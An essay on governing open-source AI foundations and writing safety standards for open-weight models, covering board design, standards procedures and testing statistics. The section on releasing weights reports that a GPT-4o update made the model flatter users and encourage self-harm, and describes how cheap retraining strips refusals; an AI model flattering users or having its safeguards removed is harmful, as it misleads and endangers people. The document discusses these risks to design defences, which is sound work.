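The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) began on 9 December 2025 as a directed fund of the Linux Foundation. It started with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. The payments company Block contributed goose, a framework for building AI agents. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for telling coding agents how a software project works. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that Block and Anthropic had each wanted a neutral home for their project and decided that one foundation would be stronger than two.

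The Linux Foundation also told The Stack that the AAIF would have a similar set-up to the PyTorch Foundation. The AAIF has its own charter, though, and its seats work differently. The Agentic AI Foundation sells membership in tiers:

| Tier | Yearly fee | Members, May 2026 | Board seats | Technical committee seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | 8, the maximum | One each | One each |
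| Gold | $200,000 | About 40 | One shared | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by staff numbers | About 130 | None | None |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities, governments) | Free | At least 12 | None | None |

The member counts are sums of the figures in the foundation's announcements, assuming that nobody left. They total 189, close to the Linux Foundation's figure of 190 in *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

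At these prices, the Platinum members pay a total of $2.8 million a year and the Gold members pay about $8 million. The Gold members contribute almost three times as much but have one board seat, while the Platinum members have eight. Under PyTorch's charter, Gold members get one seat for every three companies. That formula would give the AAIF's Gold members 13 seats, enough to outvote the Platinum members. However, PyTorch's board chooses its Gold representatives from the companies' nominees.

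In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed David Nalley of Amazon Web Services as chair and April Kyle Nassi of Google as treasurer. Anthropic, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Microsoft and OpenAI each had a representative, and Zhong Wu of Shopify represented the Gold members. The page listed nobody from Block, which still had its seat on the technical committee. Anthropic's representative chaired that committee and Microsoft's was co-chair. The foundation listed eight committee members, all of whom worked for Platinum companies.

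The board of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) appointed its technical committee, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). To join the foundation, a project needs votes from more than half the committee, at least five, and then the board's final approval. The foundation gives reasons when it turns a project down and lets it reapply after three months. The board's approval is a weak check on the committee because the same eight companies dominate both votes.

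Other Linux Foundation funds represent more groups. PyTorch's council includes people the projects choose. The Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance, which works on encryption that quantum computers cannot break, reserves one seat for an academic and up to seven for projects, according to its *TAC Charter*. The AAIF could copy either rule without giving up its sponsors' money.

The committee's choices matter most to small projects. The AAIF used to require projects to be widely used in production, which new projects rarely are. In September 2026 its chief technology officer announced a "sandbox" stage for younger projects. Surtani (2026) explains in *Catch Them Early* that a sandbox project gets a neutral home but no funding or marketing, and has twelve months to apply for the next stage. To move up, it needs users at two unrelated organisations, code from at least two organisations and a growth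 plan that a sponsor on the technical committee accepts. An independent developer must therefore persuade a committee member from one of eight companies, several of which may sell a competing product.

### How far the AAIF's projects and members can check its sponsors

Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) promises that the AAIF's projects keep full control of their technical direction, and that MCP's existing maintainers stay in charge of the protocol. This protects maintainers from the board as a whole but does less to separate them from individual sponsors. Nick Cooper, for example, sits on the AAIF's board, leads OpenAI's technical work on protocols and is one of MCP's core maintainers. He presumably understands MCP better than most board members would, but he is not an outside check on OpenAI.

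Companies without a Platinum seat have more influence in the seven working groups, which are open to members of every tier and draft proposals on subjects such as security, agent identity and regulation. In May 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page showed that Gold members chaired all seven groups, with people from OpenAI and Google among the co-chairs. The groups can shape what the board and committee consider, but they cannot adopt anything themselves.

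The technical committee meets every two weeks, anyone may observe, and the foundation keeps recordings. Nalley describes no such access to the governing board's meetings. PyTorch's board meets in private unless a majority decides otherwise, so outsiders cannot follow its arguments about money.

The best defence of the AAIF's design is that its sponsors are fierce competitors. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally", and the distribution of votes supports this, because OpenAI can win a vote only by persuading several rivals. Nalley credits this neutrality for MCP Apps, a shared format for interactive displays inside chatbots that OpenAI and Anthropic developed together and released in January 2026. But the two companies had published the proposal in November 2025, before the foundation existed, which weakens this evidence.

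The AAIF's record on new projects is more encouraging. It grew from three projects to ten by October 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). Two of the latest four came from Hugging Face and Alibaba, which have no seat on either of the bodies that approve projects. The other two came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have seats on both.

Rivalry among sponsors doesn't limit their power when they all want the same thing. Their shared interests can also benefit users, as with a common format for connecting tools, which saves every vendor trouble. But if a safety rule would delay every vendor's products, eight competitors could vote it down together, even if none of them dominated the rest.

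### Apache's individual members

The Apache Software Foundation has no company seats, because only individuals can be members. Existing members elect new ones, mostly based on their work for Apache's projects, and elect nine directors each year. David Nalley has worked under both systems. He chairs the AAIF's board as an Amazon employee, but he was Apache's president for four years as an individual.

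Apache's method of electing its board also makes it hard for one bloc to take over. Members rank the candidates, and votes beyond what a winner needs, along with votes for eliminated candidates, transfer to each voter's next choice. With nine seats to fill, a candidate with more than a tenth of the votes is certain to win one. If employees of one company held 35% of the votes and all voted together, they would be sure of three seats. Under a simpler system in which each member voted for nine candidates, a united 51% could take all nine.

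The board of the Apache Software Foundation appoints the chairs of its project committees, who are listed as vice presidents. The board rarely deals with code, but it can intervene when one company dominates a project. In 2016 it challenged the influence of DataStax, a software company, over the Cassandra database. The project's chair, a co-founder of DataStax, stepped down. Apache protected the project's independence but lost a good deal of free labour when DataStax moved much of its effort to its own paid version.

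Individual membership doesn't remove employers' influence. Many of Apache's voters work on its projects as part of their jobs, and someone whose salary depends on a company may favor that company without being told to. The system also gives power to contributors rather than the public. A hospital that relies on Apache software has no vote unless one of its staff becomes a member.

This model would also create a conflict of interest at a steward that gives grants. Apache doesn't pay people to write software, so its voters have little to gain personally from the budget. If such a steward gave votes to its best contributors, many of the voters would be its own grantees, electing the people who decide on their next grant.

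### Two ways to fill a nine-seat board

Suppose a steward has nine board seats. In one design, which is close to the AAIF's, sponsors hold eight seats, a representative of all other members holds the ninth, and five votes pass a measure. In another, sponsors, maintainers and public-interest members hold three seats each, and a measure needs six votes, including at least one from each group.

| | Eight sponsors, one other | Three from each group |
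|---|---|---|
| Sponsors can pass a measure alone | Yes, with any five | No |
| Sponsors can block a measure alone | Yes, with any five | Yes, if all three agree |
| Maintainers can block a measure alone | No seats of their own | Yes, if all three agree |
| Public-interest members can block a measure alone | No seats of their own | Yes, if all three agree |
| A mixed group can block a measure | Yes, with any five | Yes, with any four |

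In the first design, the ninth member's vote matters only when the sponsors split four to four. If every member voted by coin toss, that would happen 27% of the time, and the ninth member would have as much influence as anyone else. But sponsors vote according to their interests, and the more those interests coincide, the closer the ninth member's influence falls to zero.

The second design protects minorities but causes more deadlock. How much more depends on whether people in a group think alike. The table shows the chance that a typical measure passes if each member has a 70% chance of supporting it, first when all members decide independently and then when each group votes as a bloc.

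| | Eight sponsors, one other | Three from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Members decide separately | 90% | 72% |
| Each group votes as a bloc | 70% | 34% |

When members decide separately, nearly all the extra deadlock comes from needing six votes instead of five. Dropping the rule that requires a vote from each group would raise the pass rate only from 72% to 73%. When groups vote as blocs, dropping that rule would raise the pass rate from 34% to 78%, because any two groups could then overrule the third. A steward should therefore worry more about filling seats with delegates who must follow instructions than about the group veto itself.

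Deadlock also favours those who prefer the status quo. Three sponsors on the mixed board can block a strong safety standard even though they cannot pass a weak one, and if no standard exists yet, blocking is all they need to prevent one. The steward can reduce this advantage by deciding in advance what happens when a vote fails. For instance, last year's budget could continue for six months, and safety test results could become public after 30 days unless six members, including one from each group, vote to delay them. Members who wanted to withhold a result would then need to assemble that large majority.

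Emergencies need a separate rule. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in the steward's download site, nobody should have to wait for six votes to respond. The board could let a named security officer suspend anyone's access, with each suspension lapsing after a few days unless the board renewed it. Ruby Central had no such procedure when it removed its maintainers in 2025.

Attendance can matter as much as the number of seats. PyTorch's board can vote when members with a majority of its voting power are present, and a simple majority then normally decides. On a nine-seat board with the same rule, five people could hold a meeting and three could pass a measure. PyTorch's charter requires only 36 hours' notice of a meeting. Requiring six votes regardless of attendance would prevent three members from passing a measure at a meeting called on short notice, but every absence would then have the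 same effect as a vote against.

The mixed board works only if its three groups are separate. If all three maintainers worked for sponsors, the sponsors would in effect have six votes and would need only one public-interest member to pass anything. A limit of one seat per employer, across all three groups, would stop any company from holding more than one seat. But each maintainer could still work for a different sponsor, so the steward would also need to reserve at least two maintainer seats for people not employed by any sponsor.

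Public-interest seats are the hardest to fill. If the other directors make the appointments, they will tend to choose agreeable people. Public-interest directors who also sit on the board of a company the steward deals with, as most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors do at OpenAI, provide little independent scrutiny. Universities, consumer groups and disability organisations could each nominate someone, but a volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere will struggle to keep up with a company's paid specialists. The steward would probably have to pay these directors for their time and give them a small research budget.

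The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF, 2026) already lists the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, as a Silver member. Silver members can join working groups and nominate people to some committees, so the institute can argue its case inside the AAIF, but it has no vote on the board.

### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

A company that shares control of a project hopes others will do more of the work. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, tested whether this happens using Meta's transfer of PyTorch to a new foundation in September 2022. PyTorch stayed open source, so the transfer changed control of the project without changing anyone's right to use the code. The announcement surprised most outsiders, so they were less likely to have adjusted their plans beforehand.

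The researchers collected contributions to PyTorch on GitHub from April 2020 to September 2023. Their data covers 4,138 people, about a third of them at Meta. They focused on 964 contributors at 72 other companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose engineers at outside companies made 50 changes a month before the transfer and 70 after it, while a comparison group went from 50 to 60. The method would attribute 10 of the 20 extra changes to the transfer and the other 10 to trends that affected both groups. Some of the analysis used occasional PyTorch contributors as the comparison group.

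Outside companies' participation rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Meta's rose at first and then dropped sharply. The total number of contributors increased only slightly.

The 25% rise in the companies' participation is also small relative to the whole project, because the 72 companies made about 7% of the changes in the data and Meta made more than 70%. If the companies' changes grew at the same rate, they would have added less than 2% to the project's total, and Meta could have offset that by cutting its own work by under 3%. A steward that depends on one company's engineers should expect to have to replace some of them after it takes over.

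#### Why chip makers responded and users did not

The increase came from chip makers. To sell a chip for AI work, a manufacturer has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on it, and that code has little value anywhere else. While Meta was in charge, it could have dropped support for the chip after the manufacturer had done the work. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which a company invests too little because someone else could later make the investment worthless. Once Meta shared control, the risk fell and chip makers invested more.

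Companies that only use PyTorch, such as app developers and cloud providers, had less to fear, and their contributions did not change. They depend on the commands that all users share, which Meta was unlikely to change drastically, and the open licence guaranteed that they could keep using the code. Yue and Nagle found the same pattern when they compared the two kinds of company using contributors to TensorFlow, a similar framework that Google controls.

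This pattern makes their explanation more convincing, but other events may also have contributed to it. Meta announced two large rounds of layoffs within six months of the transfer, which could explain some of the fall in its contributions. In early 2023, PyTorch released a version with a redesigned compiler, which gave chip makers new work to do. The comparison with TensorFlow helps account for events that affected both frameworks, but not for changes specific to PyTorch.

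Nvidia and AMD also received board seats when the foundation began. Their employees may have contributed more because the project was neutral, or because their employers now had a vote. The result may therefore be better evidence about the effect of giving votes to companies with a lot to lose than about the effect of neutrality.

It is also unclear how PyTorch's board would protect a chip maker. Yue and Nagle suggest that the board might weigh in on whether PyTorch keeps supporting a particular company's technology, but the current charter bars it from technical management. The board's power to replace the lead maintainer may be enough of a deterrent.

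Nagle's research laboratory receives funding from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, though the paper says neither had a role in its design, analysis or editorial decisions. The funding is a reason for some caution, because the Linux Foundation stands to gain from evidence that projects attract more contributors after joining it. But the paper plainly reports that Meta pulled back and that the overall gain was small, and neither finding helps the foundation promote itself.

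The study cannot show whether shared control makes AI safer, because it measures who contributed and PyTorch's board was not setting safety requirements. Chip makers responded because the change protected their investments. A strict safety standard could threaten those investments, and the same companies might then use their new votes to oppose it.

### What the Open Secure AI Alliance's transfer could change

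In July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and open-source organisations that develops open tools to protect AI systems. By early September, the alliance had moved to the Linux Foundation, which had been a partner from the start. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomes the move and wonders why Nvidia didn't begin there. He expects companies to contribute more readily now that the alliance no longer looks like an Nvidia project.

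A transfer can change a project's formal owner long before it changes who approves changes to its code. At PyTorch, a board of several companies quickly took over business decisions from Meta. Outside engineers could propose changes to the main code, but as late as July 2024, according to Yue and Nagle, only Meta employees could give final approval, because Meta ran its own products directly from that code.

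The Open Secure AI Alliance was only about two months old when it moved, so Nvidia had little time to build up that kind of control. Nvidia's control under the new arrangement will still depend on who employs the engineers, who can approve changes to the tools and how many votes Nvidia has. If most of the engineers work for Nvidia, it could nearly stop the alliance's work by reassigning them, no matter who owns the name.

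Yue and Nagle's results suggest watching Nvidia's rival chipmakers. They have the most to lose if security tools work best on Nvidia hardware, so they should be the first to contribute more if they believe the transfer is real. Companies that only use the tools may not change their behaviour.

The alliance also works on vulnerability disclosure, meaning how and when to tell people about security flaws. Someone will probably find a serious flaw in Nvidia's own software eventually. If an Nvidia employee can delay publication without anyone else's agreement, the move to the Linux Foundation will have added very little independence where it matters most.

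## Writing safety standards for models that anyone can modify

A steward writing a safety standard for open-weight models has to deal with companies that will try to shape the text and with anyone who alters a model after its developer publishes the weights. Standards bodies have dealt with company influence for decades and have good rules for it. Altered models are a much newer problem, and researchers have only partial answers.

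### Seven steps from proposal to standard

The American National Standards Institute accredits the organisations that write US national standards. In its *Essential Requirements*, ANSI (2025) sets the minimum procedure they must follow, and ANSI (2026) had each of them confirm this year that it complies with that edition. A steward could follow the same steps without seeking accreditation:

1. **Scope.** The organisation announces what it plans to write and takes comments for 30 days. If someone objects that the plan duplicates an existing standard, the interested parties must meet to discuss it.
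2. **Membership.** Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. For a safety standard, no single interest, such as producers or users, normally fills more than a third of the voting group.
3. **Public draft.** The organisation publishes the draft for comment, usually for at least 60 days in total if someone in a World Trade Organization (WTO) country asks.
4. **Answers.** Everyone who objects gets a written decision with reasons. Unresolved objections go to the voters, who may change their votes, and any substantive change to the draft goes out for comment again.
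5. **Vote.** In ANSI's example of a consensus rule, a majority of the group must cast a vote and two-thirds of those voting, leaving out abstentions, must approve.
6. **Appeal.** People harmed by a failure of procedure can appeal, and the organisation must handle the appeal impartially and decide it in writing.
7. **Revision.** Within five years the organisation must revise, reaffirm or withdraw the standard, unless it gets an extension.

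The limit on membership stops developers from blocking a safety standard on their own under the two-thirds vote, but they can still block one by persuading one other member to abstain. Suppose a group has four developers, four users and four members from neither side. If all the developers oppose a standard and everyone else supports it, the standard passes by eight votes to four, exactly two-thirds. If one user abstains, it gets seven votes out of eleven, or 64%, and fails.

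ANSI also forbids making a vote conditional on membership of any organisation, so the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee, whose seats come only with Platinum membership, could not serve as the voting group for an American national standard. Voters must disclose any money they get from the organisation writing the standard, because that funding may change which interest they represent. If a steward gives grants, a university researcher who receives one might count as representing developers, even if they look neutral.

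Five years is too long to wait to update an AI standard. ANSI allows an alternative called continuous maintenance, in which anyone can propose a change at any time and the group considers proposals following a published schedule. A steward should probably use it, and should also give each test an expiry date, because developers can train their models on test questions once they are public.

In 2000, a WTO committee agreed on six principles for international standards, which Weiss (2016) lists as openness, transparency, impartiality and consensus, relevance and effectiveness, coherence, and the "development dimension". The last, which ANSI's rules mostly lack, means that people in developing countries should have a real chance to take part. Weiss stresses that the process makes a standard international, whatever the organisation calls itself. A steward that describes itself as global would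 need to hold meetings at varied hours, translate drafts and pay some participants' costs.

### How steel companies packed a vote

The National Fire Protection Association writes the most influential electrical code in the United States, and many state and local governments adopt it as law with little change. In 1980 Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit (tubing for electrical wires), asked the association to approve its product. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of a later hearing.

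According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel companies then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. The companies paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

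Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to act because the steel companies had circumvented its rules without violating them. A jury later found that Allied had unreasonably restrained trade and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court rejected Allied's claim to immunity and held that following the association's rules did not by itself make Allied's conduct legitimate.

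There was, however, some scientific reason to fear that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in tall buildings, and the jury accepted that Allied had acted partly because it genuinely believed the product was unsafe. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. People who object to an AI standard will often have the same mixture of motives, so a steward needs rules that work without proof of bad faith.

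Requiring a larger majority would have made it easier for the steel companies to block the proposal. If all 230 recruits voted, the result without them would have been 390 to 164 in favour, or 70%. The companies needed 226 recruits to defeat the proposal under a simple majority, but would have needed only 32 under a two-thirds rule. Requiring a larger majority makes it harder to pass a standard by packing a meeting, but easier to block one that way. The better protection is to settle the list of voters, balanced by interest, before the standard is drafted.

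The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, tries to avoid counting votes. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how it uses "rough consensus" instead. A working group's chair asks people what is wrong with a proposal and decides whether the group has properly considered each objection. If five people raise a serious technical fault and nobody answers it, there is no consensus, even if a hundred others support the proposal. The chair can proceed, however, if a hundred people recruited to the discussion repeat an objection the group has already answered and cannot explain why the answer is wrong.

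Under this method, the steel companies would have had to argue about fumes instead of filling seats, and Indian Head would have had to answer them. It also discourages members from trading away valid objections to each other's proposals, because the faults would remain in the standard. But it gives the chair a lot of power. Resnick admits that if a chair overruled a large crowd, an appeal would be extremely hard to sort out.

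A steward could combine the two methods, using rough consensus to settle the technical content and a balanced vote to adopt the result. The chair should not work for a company that the standard would affect.

### The dispute over the Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) ran an unusually open drafting process for its definition of open-source AI but still divided its supporters. Volunteers examined existing systems and voted on which parts someone would need in order to use, study, modify and share them. OSI published a series of drafts, took comments online and held workshops in several countries. Before its board adopted the definition, OSI tested it on real models. Pythia and OLMo, both from nonprofit laboratories, met it, while Meta's Llama 2 did not.

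Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected to OSI's decision not to make developers release all their training data. They said people cannot fully study or rebuild a model without its data, so the definition gave up the freedoms that "open source" had always promised. OSI answered that developers often have no legal right to share data such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would exclude nearly every useful model. But Meta complained that the definition was already too strict.

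Some critics suspected that OSI had accommodated its sponsors, which include large AI companies. The final definition gives that suspicion only modest support, since it excludes models from Meta, one of the sponsors. The dispute continued in OSI's March 2025 board election, when two candidates ran on a promise to reconsider the definition. OSI disqualified both because they would not sign its standard board agreement without changes. OSI may have applied its rules correctly, but the definition's opponents now had a grievance about procedure as well. An appeal panel from outside the board would have given them another place to take their complaints.

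A different scope might also have reduced the conflict. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into classes according to which components their developers release, so its drafters did not have to label every model either open or not open. But buyers and legislators usually want a simple yes or no. A steward writing a safety standard will face the same choice, and it should decide early whether the standard will be pass-or-fail or graded.

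### What developers lose when they release weights

Developers of closed models can correct mistakes after release. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, it restored an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to explain why safety methods designed for closed models transfer badly to open-weight models.

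Open release also prevents the developer from seeing how people use the model. A company that runs its own model can spot a customer who keeps asking for help with fraud and close the account, and it can put a filter between the model and the user. People who run a downloaded model can switch off such a filter and retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which less than $200 of computing was enough to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

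Safeguards can also disappear by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A hospital that trains a model further on its own records could unintentionally make it less safe. If the original developer later publishes a repair, the hospital benefits only if someone there notices and installs it.

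Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It is the closest thing yet to a draft standard for advanced open-weight models. They argue that a developer should assess the worst version that a skilled and well-funded group could make from the weights, and should therefore treat a given ability as dangerous at a lower level than it would in a closed model. They then sort models into zones:

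- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile changes, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with restrictions, such as access for approved researchers or release in stages.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line for serious harm, so the developer suspends release.

For instance, Z.AI had approved security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and published the weights last. But Z.AI helped write the framework that cites GLM-5.3 as a good example. The zones also depend heavily on a "holistic judgment" that also considers how well society could cope with the harm, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. A steward adopting the scheme would have to add specific tests and pass marks, with a voting group in which developers hold at most a third of the seats.

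### Rules about developers, models and documents

A standard can regulate how a developer works, how its model behaves, or what it publishes.

| Subject of the rule | Example | What an assessor examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's process | Repeat the safety tests after any major change | Records and staff | A careful process can still produce a dangerous model |
| Model's behaviour | Fail fewer than 1% of a set of test prompts | The model itself | The result covers only the version and conditions tested |
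| Documentation | Publish how the developer filtered its training data | The published report | An honest report can describe a bad model |

Process rules suit risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. Tse and colleagues propose that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, training methods, model design, tools the model can use or way they release it. An assessor can check whether a developer did this without having to decide how dangerous the model is. These rules burden small teams most, since they may have nobody free to keep the records.

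The Apache Software Foundation has started with process, launching a Responsible AI Initiative in April 2026. The initiative presented its charter to Apache's board in August. Khudairi (2026) reports in *What the ASF Responsible AI Initiative Has Built So Far* that it builds on Apache's existing guidelines, which cover human oversight, licensing, security and documentation. The initiative is drafting recommendations for projects that use AI to help write software, and rules for the donated money and computing time those projects receive. Apache also hosts Sourcelume, a project that makes tools for recording where training data came from.

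This scope makes sense for Apache because it covers work that Apache's own projects do and can inspect. Apache has not tried to say which AI models are safe. The initiative also relies on gifts from AI companies. For example, it scanned 230 code repositories for security flaws in three days through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. An organization that accepts such gifts can fairly easily write rules about how volunteers should use AI, but it would find it much harder to write rules that a donor's model could fail.

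Documentation rules are the easiest to check, and current reports omit much of what such rules could require. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight language model families released in 2025. Six mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. One, gpt-oss, reported tests of how the model behaved after hostile retraining. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or making modified copies traceable. Developers may have done some of this without reporting it, which is a good reason to require them to state whether they did.

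A steward with little money could begin with such a reporting rule. It would produce the evidence needed for a later standard for behaviour, and a small developer could comply in a few days. People might assume a model is safe because its report is complete, so the rule should require developers to publish poor results as prominently as good ones.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

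Most safety training teaches a model not to reveal information it has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it works better to keep the model from learning that information. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one on all the data and, for the others, removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

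The team tested what the models had learned with exam questions about biology that relates to biological threats but is not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so the team first removed questions that other models could answer without reading the question. On a version of the exam that hid the alternative answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

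The team then trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Further training on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid the safeguards added later. The Wikipedia result may matter more for a standard, because far more people adapt models for innocent reasons than for harmful ones.

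Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and none of the defences the team tried withstood every attack. The models were small by current standards, and an exam measures only a model's knowledge, while causing harm would take more than that. The team that designed the filter also ran the tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a tenfold gain in resistance from filtering, but that figure appears to come from the same experiment.

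Other evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss seemed ineffective, and that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or traits such as rudeness. Filtering may also be a poor fit for computer security, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

A standard could reasonably require developers of large new models to filter material from a few fields out of their training data and report what they removed. Most grantees could not meet that requirement, because a small team that builds on someone else's published weights cannot change the data the original developer used. Such teams would instead have to report which base model they chose and why.

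### Testing a model after someone has retrained it

Testing a released model shows how it behaves when unmodified. To learn what it could do after others modify it, an assessor has to retrain it as an attacker would and measure the result. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these versions did not reach OpenAI's thresholds for high capability.

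This is better evidence than a count of refusals, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. But OpenAI set the thresholds, did the training and decided whether to publish the model. A team that wants to release a model has little reason to keep trying to make it dangerous after its first attempts fail.

A safeguard can perform much better in its developer's tests than in other people's. Inventors of tamper-resistant training often report that their safeguards survive thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where each step is a small adjustment to the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best safeguards of this kind have survived only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. A standard that relied on the inventors' figures would have passed safeguards that were much weaker than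 reported.

There is also no agreed way to run these tests. Results depend on the tester's data, the settings of the training program and the kind of change the tester makes. A safeguard that survives one kind of change may fail against another. Researchers also measure effort in different units, including steps, tokens, computing power and hours of work. In a November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the available safeguards for open-weight models immature.

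A workable rule would therefore set a budget. It might require that an outside team with a fixed amount of computing power, money and time fail to raise the model's score on a hazardous subject above a stated level. The team's best attempt should decide the result, since an attacker would also use the best version. The steward should increase the budget as retraining gets cheaper. The standard should not include the team's methods, but the assessors will need to share them in confidence so that others can check their work.

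### From an aim to a pass mark

Suppose a steward wants models that give health advice to be safe in an emergency. That aim can't be tested as stated, so the drafters could require the model to tell users to call an ambulance when they describe symptoms on a published list, such as crushing chest pain. Doctors who do not work for the developer would write a large pool of prompts. An assessor would draw some at random, put each to the model in a new conversation, and have two people mark the answers against a written guide.

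The standard must also say how many failures it will tolerate. If the model fails on a proportion *p* of prompts like these, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance of seeing no failures is 4.9%, and it is lower still if the model fails more often. So 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 0.1%, the assessor needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence.

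Demanding a perfect score is harsh on good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the requirement, would still fail at least once in 300 trials about 26% of the time. More trials allow the standard to forgive a few failures with the same confidence:

| Failures allowed | Trials to support a rate below 1% | Trials to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
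| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 4 | 915 | 9,150 |

If the steward ran 1,000 trials and allowed up to four failures, the good model would pass more than 99% of the time, while a model that failed 1% of trials would pass about 3% of the time. The extra trials would cost money, mostly to pay the people marking the answers, but they would spare good developers from failing through bad luck.

Repeated attempts can make a safety test much easier to pass. A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but if its developer can take the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. The standard should therefore require developers to register each attempt in advance and publish every result.

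The trials must also be independent. If the doctors wrote only 30 situations and someone reworded each one ten times, the model might handle all ten versions of a situation the same way. The assessor would then effectively have 30 trials rather than 300, and could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Even a well-run test covers only one version of the model, with particular settings, on prompts like those in the pool. The results do not apply to the same model after further training, or after someone compresses it to run on a phone. If the doctors wrote the prompts in English, the test does not show how the model would respond in Bengali. The 1% figure applies to prompts drawn at random, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for the one wording that causes a failure. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, the model would give the wrong advice in a thousand of every million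 conversations about emergencies.

### How MLCommons drafted a safety benchmark

MLCommons, an industry and academic group that also measures the speed of AI chips, has faced most of these problems. In April 2024 it published a trial version of its safety benchmark and warned people not to use it to judge whether a system was safe. After taking comments, it released the first full version, AILuminate, that December, covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice. MLCommons published 12,000 practice prompts and kept a similar number secret, so that developers could prepare for the test without training their models on it.

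AILuminate gave each system one of five grades. A system with the highest grade could give harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts, or at most 11 in a set of 12,000. MLCommons used other AI models to mark the answers. If they wrongly marked one safe answer in a thousand as harmful, a perfectly safe system would get about 12 bad marks, enough to miss the top grade. The middle grades compared a system with existing open models, so they measured its relative safety, not whether it was safe enough to use.

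Many of the people who designed the AILuminate benchmark worked for companies whose products it would grade. They brought knowledge that outsiders lacked, and the secret prompts and published method limited how far any one company could tilt the benchmark in its own favor. But an interest that the companies shared could still affect the design. The first version tested single questions, not long conversations, and it did not test retrained models. Both choices made the benchmark cheaper and easier to repeat, but they left out conditions in which models tend to do worse. A steward could use a benchmark like this to check released models, but it would need a separate test for how those models could behave after others modify them.

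### Can a standard mean much once anyone can alter the model?

The case against a standard is that people who want to do harm will not follow it, and they need only one copy of a model without safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled group can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, so people who want to do harm don't have to make that copy themselves. A good grade for the original model might then reassure the public without reducing the danger. The standard would also take honest developers' time and money, and might push the smallest of them out.

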